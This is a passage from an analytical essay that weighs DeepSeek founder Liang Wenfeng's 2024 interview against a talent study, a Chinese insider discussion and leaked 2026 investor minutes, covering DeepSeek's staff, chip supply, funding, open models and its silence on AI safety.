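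DeepSeek had already made some progress on this kind of inefficiency. It reported that training V2 cost 42.5% less than training its earlier 67-billion-parameter model, so the same money bought about 1.7 times as much training. That is most of one of the two doublings in Liang's fourfold estimate. But the comparison is with DeepSeek's own older model, and foreign labs were improving too. Liang gave his estimate two months after V2 came out, so he evidently didn't think V2 had closed the gap.

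### Was the team all local?

Liang told Yu that nobody on the V2 team had come back from overseas and that "they are all local." He described them as recent graduates of top universities, doctoral students in their fourth or fifth year, and people a few years out of university. He said China might not have the world's top 50 experts, but perhaps it could train them.

The fullest check on this is Zegart and Johnston's 2025 white paper from the Hoover Institution at Stanford, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*. They searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research publications, for the 223 people named on DeepSeek's five main papers, which run from January 2024 to the R1 paper a year later. They found profiles for 211 and a record of employers or universities for 201.

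| Record in OpenAlex | Authors | Share of the 201 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one Chinese institution | 197 | 98% |
| Chinese institutions only | 111 | 55% |
| At least one US institution | 49 | 24% |
| A US institution in 2025 | 15 | 7% |

Of the 49 researchers with American ties, 31 had spent only a year in the United States. Zegart and Johnston conclude that China can now train first-rate AI researchers at home, and that the United States can no longer assume the best people will come and stay.

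The study covers the team Liang described, but the white paper gives no separate career figures for it. The V2 paper, one of the five studied, has 156 authors. Not all were researchers, since nearly a third worked in data annotation, business or compliance. The closest test of Liang's description comes from the 31 people who signed all five papers and therefore worked on V2. OpenAlex had career records for 28 of them, and 14 of those had spent time at institutions outside China.

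That appears to contradict Liang, though some of the records look wrong. Zegart and Johnston list Liang among those who moved repeatedly between China and the United States, but according to Waves, he has always had a local background and studied at Zhejiang University. Their key team includes one person with a past post at Pharmaron, a drug-research contractor, and another with a past post at Hoshi University, a pharmacy school in Tokyo. The American institutions include a children's hospital and a fuel-cell company. Many Chinese researchers share the same name in roman letters, and OpenAlex has probably merged the records of some DeepSeek engineers with those of other people.

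Zegart and Johnston say that DeepSeek's staff were "not so green after all", because the average author had published 61 works. The median was 24. Both figures are surprisingly high for a team that Liang described as mostly students and recent graduates. Merged records would also explain this, since some profiles would then combine several people's careers.

Such errors would make the team look more foreign than it was. Gaps in the catalogue would make it look more local, since someone who took a master's degree abroad without publishing might leave no trace. Liang also may not have counted a colleague who spent one year abroad as a returnee. The study supports his broader point that China educated most of these people, but it can't settle whether every member of the V2 team was local. That claim was convenient for Liang, whose rare interviews, Xu told ChinaTalk, always have "a recruiting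 element".

### An unusual company

Even if DeepSeek's team was trained entirely in China, its success would not show that Chinese companies in general can do the same. In the same ChinaTalk interview, Xu warned against generalizing because of how the company worked. DeepSeek was under no pressure to make money. It had run its own data centre since about 2019, a habit from quantitative trading, so its engineers knew how to get the most from their hardware. For R1, they wrote instructions at a lower level than Nvidia's standard software. Researchers could try ideas immediately, without waiting weeks for chips.

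Xu said that Liang had once tried to raise venture capital and failed because Chinese investors did not want to fund such a vague and idealistic project. If so, DeepSeek's independence was partly an accident, and China's usual way of funding start-ups would not have produced it.

Xu saw a wider lesson in the contrast with chip manufacturing. A Chinese chipmaker trying to catch up with Taiwan can hire one or two veterans who already know the process, and the state can pay for the equipment. In AI, nobody knows the next step, so experience counts for less and young researchers have a better chance. That makes it easier to believe that Chinese graduates could do original work, but they would still need an employer willing to let them try, as Liang's complaint about how Chinese companies organise talented people also suggests.

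National pride was also a factor. Xu described Chinese engineers who would fix bugs for free in the middle of the night because a Silicon Valley company was using their software, and who wanted to prove that Chinese technology was more than theft and imitation. Schneider noticed that Liang talked mostly about curiosity and sharing in his 2023 interview, and more about showing other Chinese engineers that they could innovate in his 2024 one.

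### What Chinese insiders thought

A closed-door discussion hosted by the venture capital firm Shixiang on 26 January offers a wider set of Chinese opinions. ChinaTalk translated it two days later, with Irene Zhang among the four named authors. The notes record views rather than findings and don't attribute remarks to individuals. Geopolitechs' translation, *An Informative Closed-Door Discussion on DeepSeek*, stresses that the exchange was private.

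ChinaTalk said it had machine-translated points 18 to 48, a long technical section, and most of that section was available only to paying subscribers. Cosmia Nebula (2025) made a new translation of those points for *A High Level Closed-Door Session Discussing DeepSeek* and copied the rest from ChinaTalk. The remarks most relevant to Chinese innovation are all outside the machine-translated section.

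One conclusion was that DeepSeek had shown China to be three to nine months behind the United States, rather than the two years outsiders had assumed. This answers Liang less fully than it appears, because a company can stay three months behind forever by copying quickly. The participants recognized this too. According to ChinaTalk's text, they said that China was "still replicating technical solutions", that OpenAI had come up with reasoning models, and that the next contest would be over who had the next idea of that kind.

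They also estimated that a follower needs about a tenth of the computing power that a pioneer does, because the pioneer also uses computing power on experiments that fail. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later found some support for this. Several labs matched o1 within months, sometimes with several times less computing power, though Epoch AI doubted that such savings were enough to close the gap with the leaders.

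The tenfold saving and Liang's fourfold penalty can both be true because they measure different things. If a pioneer needs 100 units to discover how to build a model, an equally skilled follower might need 10, and a follower with Liang's inefficiencies might need 40, which is still less than half of what the pioneer needed. If the Chinese lab then tries to make the next discovery itself, it loses the follower's saving but keeps the penalty, so it would need 400 units for work that took the pioneer 100. On these rough numbers, a chip shortage hurts a Chinese lab most when it stops imitating and tries to innovate, as Liang wanted.

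The participants agreed that demand for computing power was strong and that no company had enough. It is less clear what they expected in the long run. ChinaTalk's translation says that "questions about computing power will remain", and its introduction presents this as a core conclusion that matched the newsletter's own coverage. Momentum Asia's translation of the same point says that computing power "will not be a limiting factor" in the long term. The two translations can't both be right, so it is worth checking the Chinese before quoting the session on the long-term need for chips.

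## How much a translated founder interview can prove

Even a perfect translation can only establish what Liang said. Most readers wanted to know what he believed, or what was true of DeepSeek or China. He could have been insincere or mistaken in what he said.

A comment below ChinaTalk's translation shows how quickly a reader can draw a conclusion about a whole country from a remark. When Yu suggested that Liang was good at spotting unusual talent, Liang replied that DeepSeek hires for passion and curiosity, and said of his staff, in ChinaTalk's English, "Their desire to do research often comes before making money." The commenter had told ChinaTalk in October 2023 that China would lag for a while, but now thought the interview suggested "a big shift in the AI talent ecosystem".

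Liang did say it, and he probably believed it. He had just told Yu that anyone on the team could use the training chips without approval, which suggests he didn't think they were there only for the pay. But he was their employer, and job applicants can guess what such an employer wants to hear. To show a shift across China, the commenter would have needed to look at other companies and earlier years. In 2026 Liang told investors that losing staff was DeepSeek's greatest risk, and that share options worth fairly large sums had reduced it a good deal. His researchers may well have put research first, but by then he wasn't relying on that to keep them.

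### Dates, motives and admiration

Waves published the interview in July 2024, two months after V2 came out and before OpenAI had announced o1, so nothing in it describes how DeepSeek built V3 or R1. This was easy to miss because ChinaTalk praised the "latest R1 model", by which it meant the preview. On 28 January 2025 ChinaTalk also misdated the interview to November, the month it had published its own translation. That mistake makes Liang's remarks seem four months more recent and places them in the month when DeepSeek first had a reasoning model to show.

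An old interview can still be good evidence of a company's direction. Liang told Yu that mathematics and code were closed, verifiable systems in which a model could teach itself to a high level, which is close to how DeepSeek later trained R1. His remarks about money and chips described the company's circumstances that summer, which could change within months.

Liang also had reasons to say these things whether or not they were true. A founder who sounds idealistic attracts researchers, and one who can't buy the best chips would gain if Washington relaxed its rules. But he probably wasn't lobbying, because he was speaking Chinese to a Chinese business outlet six months before the crash and could hardly have expected American officials to read the interview. This is weaker evidence that his idealism was sincere, because the people he wanted to hire read Chinese. The West hadn't entirely ignored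 him by then, either. Waves' introduction quotes praise for V2 from the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis, from a former OpenAI employee and from Jack Clark.

Waves admired Liang. It headlined the interview "the ultimate tale of Chinese tech idealism" and introduced him as a technological idealist who puts right and wrong before profit and loss. Liang never calls himself an idealist in the interview, so anyone who quotes the word is quoting Waves. ChinaTalk gave the translation its own headline, about a quiet giant "leading China's AI race", and so introduced English readers to a competitor rather than the idealist Waves had presented to Chinese readers.

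Yu did press Liang, telling him that he was running a business, not a public-interest institute, and asking whether DeepSeek stuck to research because its models weren't good enough yet. But she didn't ask him for figures on chips or costs, and nobody in the article disputes his account.

### Criticism in print

Those objections come from comparing the documents. Published criticism of how people used the interview is much harder to find. Jeffrey Ding translates Chinese writing on AI for English readers in *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?* and other issues of the newsletter ChinAI, but he doesn't seem to have written about how those readers used Liang's words. No other China specialist seems to have published a full critique either. The criticism that did appear addressed how outsiders read DeepSeek in general.

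The University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation called DeepSeek "an outlier" without strong ties to the government, and thought it showed that some of China's best innovation comes from where officials least expect it. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* partly answers this and Kevin Xu's similar warning. It recalls early doubts that Chinese start-ups with less money could repeat DeepSeek's recipe. The makers of Kimi proved those doubts wrong with their K2 model in July 2025, and Z.ai, Qwen and MiniMax followed.

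So other Chinese labs could build strong open models without a hedge fund behind them. It doesn't follow that they shared Liang's outlook, and he didn't think they all did. In the 2026 minutes he says that one rival, whose name somebody has blanked out, publishes its models as though forced to, while DeepSeek does it by choice. (He would say that, of course.)

In an interview with the Columbia Journalism Review, Viola Zhou, a reporter at Rest of World, objected to headlines that treated DeepSeek as a Chinese answer to America or to the chip ban. Zhou had been reading posts by DeepSeek's researchers, who were proud of their model and happily discussing technical problems with Americans. Zhou pointed out that people do things for all kinds of reasons and didn't mention Liang's interview, but the point also applies to readers who turned his remarks about curiosity into a national strategy.

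The sharpest objection to the use of the chip-ban sentence came from an anonymous reader who commented on ChinaTalk's interview with Brundage. The reader wrote that nobody doubts export controls hurt China, but that a punch in the gut is different from being sent back to the Stone Age. Liang's complaint is good evidence of the lesser harm. Brundage didn't claim that it proved anything worse, but people who cited Liang to show that the controls were "working" often didn't make clear which kind of harm they meant.

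### The leaked meeting

A second long record of Liang talking appeared in 2026 and can be used to check the first. According to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, DeepSeek completed its first outside funding round in May, and Liang spent about four hours online with investors. In July a purported transcript of the meeting spread across the Chinese internet. The meeting took place at least a few weeks before the leak, since Liang tells the investors that the last model came out at the end of April and the next would probably follow at the end of June.

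Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the text, and the published versions are edited. The technology news site Tencent Tech obtained and collated one version. Wu's *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng's Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point* names Gu Lingyu as the editor of that transcript and Xu Qingyang and Su Yang as the original editors. Wu's version sorts Liang's remarks by topic into 118 items, which separates his answers from the questions. Sinocism (2026) published another outlet's lightly edited text, translated by the AI model Claude. The Low Down's "full transcript" is a selection of 13 questions and answers.

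Some of the errors are serious. In Wu's text, Liang says that "not open-sourcing" is a form of restraint, the reverse of what he argues everywhere else. Wu suspects a transcription mistake and is right, because another Chinese version of the sentence has "open source". In The Low Down's version, an investor asks about a coding agent catching up to the "MILES/office level", and a note explains that Miles is DeepSeek's training software. The investor almost certainly said Mythos and Opus, two Anthropic models.

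The document nevertheless looks broadly genuine. Liang was reportedly so angry about the leak that he paused a new funding round and delayed plans to list the company, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, published in August 2026. The minutes are also a useful check on the interview because Liang thought he was speaking privately. The host asked the investors not to pass on figures, especially the number of chips. Liang still had an audience to please, but here it was investors rather than the interview's readers.

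### What changed after 2024

| Subject | The 2024 interview | The 2026 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Outside money | No plans to raise any in the short term | DeepSeek has raised it and wants to spend it fast |
| Main obstacle | The ban on advanced chips, and not money | Too few chips, and less capital than American labs |
| Gap with the United States | Originality versus imitation | Computing power, which explains all the other gaps |
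| Open models | DeepSeek will not switch to closed ones | Its strongest models will probably stay open |
| Pricing | A small margin above cost | Servers pay for themselves in ten months |

The funding round looks like the clearest reversal of what Liang said in the 2024 interview, but he had ruled out raising money only "in the short term", and the round closed 22 months later. ChinaTalk's introduction left out that qualification and said that DeepSeek had "no plans to fundraise". DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), including 20 billion from Liang himself and 10 billion from Tencent. Sinocism's text says this broke Liang's principle of "no fundraising, no IPO, no commercialization", and Wu also calls it a reversal. But Liang had also told Yu that nothing stopped DeepSeek from building applications if it needed to. Readers who took the interview as a promise never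 to raise or make money were disappointed, though Liang hadn't promised that.

His contrast between money and chips holds up less well, because by 2026 a lack of money was part of the problem too. In the minutes, he says he would be delighted to turn all the new money into Nvidia chips within six months but can't find enough of them at a sensible price, which fits what he told Yu. But he also attributes China's shortage of computing power to Chinese companies investing much less than American ones. He says even the whole 50 billion yuan would not let DeepSeek train a model as large as the biggest American ones.

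Liang went further on chips than he had in 2024. He told investors that all of DeepSeek's shortcomings against the Americans, in talent, models and applications, came down to computing power. Two years earlier he had told Yu that Chinese companies lacked confidence and didn't know how to organise talented people. The analysts who turned his 2024 remark into a "primary constraint" therefore went beyond what he had said at the time, though he later agreed with them.

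Yet earlier in the same meeting he says that keeping the team together is DeepSeek's only real challenge, and that it is not short of money or resources. He seems to have been answering different questions, one about what could stop DeepSeek from ever reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the other about why it was behind. He could sound certain of opposite things depending on which passage someone quoted alone.

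The promise of openness has held up best. DeepSeek has released every model since R1 under the permissive MIT licence, as ChinaTalk notes, and Liang repeated the policy to people who had just paid billions for a share of the company and might have preferred secrecy. That is better evidence of sincerity than anything he told Waves. He was more cautious this time, though. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, which relies on the Chinese outlet Yicai, reports only that the most advanced models are "likely" to stay open. Liang also argued that openness doesn't hurt DeepSeek's income as long as it settles for a moderate profit, because other companies can't run its models as cheaply, but that they would undercut it if it tried to earn a hundred times its costs.

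Liang Wenfeng's idea of a moderate profit is a large one. He told investors that DeepSeek sets prices so that a server pays for itself in ten months. He expects an Nvidia chip to last about five years, so the server would bring in six times what it cost, and at least one person in the meeting thought that was too much. DeepSeek had already calculated a 545% margin for R1 in February 2025, according to ChinaTalk. The "small profit margin" he described to Yu was for V2 and may have been accurate at the time, but nobody outside the company could check.

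One remark in the minutes is inaccurate as stated. An investor asked whether DeepSeek resembled Bell Labs, the research arm of the old American telephone monopoly, and Liang answered that DeepSeek had to support itself because the government would not give it a cent. But China's national AI investment fund had put 1 billion yuan into the round. Liang may have meant only that DeepSeek would get no subsidies, and ChinaTalk advises against taking him literally. It thinks he wanted to reassure investors that he would be careful with money.

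### "Noncompliant chips"

Liang also told the investors that Huawei had allotted DeepSeek 16,000 of its new Ascend 950 chips, fewer than the big internet companies got. He said those companies needed Huawei more because DeepSeek could, in ChinaTalk's translation, "acquire some noncompliant chips". He said he was buying from Huawei mainly to support Chinese hardware.

Liang doesn't say which chips he means, whether DeepSeek already had any, or whether they break American or Chinese rules. If he meant American export rules, as most readers will assume, the ban was less effective than his 2024 complaint suggested. It was still a serious obstacle, because he couldn't get enough chips even though he was willing to pay extra. His remark also doesn't show that DeepSeek was evading the rules when it trained R1. Participants in the Shixiang discussion of January 2025 said that DeepSeek took compliance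 seriously and had bought no chips that broke the rules. Both accounts could be right, since Liang was speaking more than a year later.

In the minutes, Liang also says that DeepSeek has computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, and that most of it arrived in the past month or two. DeepSeek would then have had the equivalent of fewer than 10,000 before the spring of 2026, which is very hard to reconcile with the 50,000 Hopper chips that Patel and Amodei credited it with in the old argument over its stock. It fits well with the Shixiang estimate of 10,000 A100s and 3,000 H800s, which comes to a little over 6,000 because an A100 has roughly a third of the power of an H100. Liang may have left out rented machines or High-Flyer's own, and a founder who wants money for chips has some reason to count low. Even so, his figure is the best evidence so far that the 50,000 figure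 was wrong.

### Silence about safety

ChinaTalk noted in its November 2024 introduction that DeepSeek's mission statement, unlike those of other AGI companies, mentioned neither safety nor the stakes for humanity, only curiosity about AGI. In August 2026 it noticed the same gap in the minutes, which covered four hours and never mentioned the dangers of AGI.

Liang did not mention losing control of AI partly because nobody asked about it. Yu wanted to know how soon AGI would arrive, and the investors were most worried about training models on Chinese chips. But Liang had a natural opening to raise the subject when he told the investors that models would learn continuously, then develop their own successors, and eventually build robots. He liked this order because each step would save DeepSeek work on the next. A founder who worried about losing control of such systems would probably have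 mentioned it there. The risks he did raise were staff leaving and a shortage of chips.

This is some evidence of Liang's priorities but very little evidence of how DeepSeek tests its models. The Shixiang participants had brought up safety in January 2025 as a commercial matter, because they thought DeepSeek would have to work on it to win acceptance in Europe and America. Brundage and Schneider had expected dangerous models to end DeepSeek's openness, but Liang has not said, in the interview or in the minutes, what capabilities would lead him to withhold a model.
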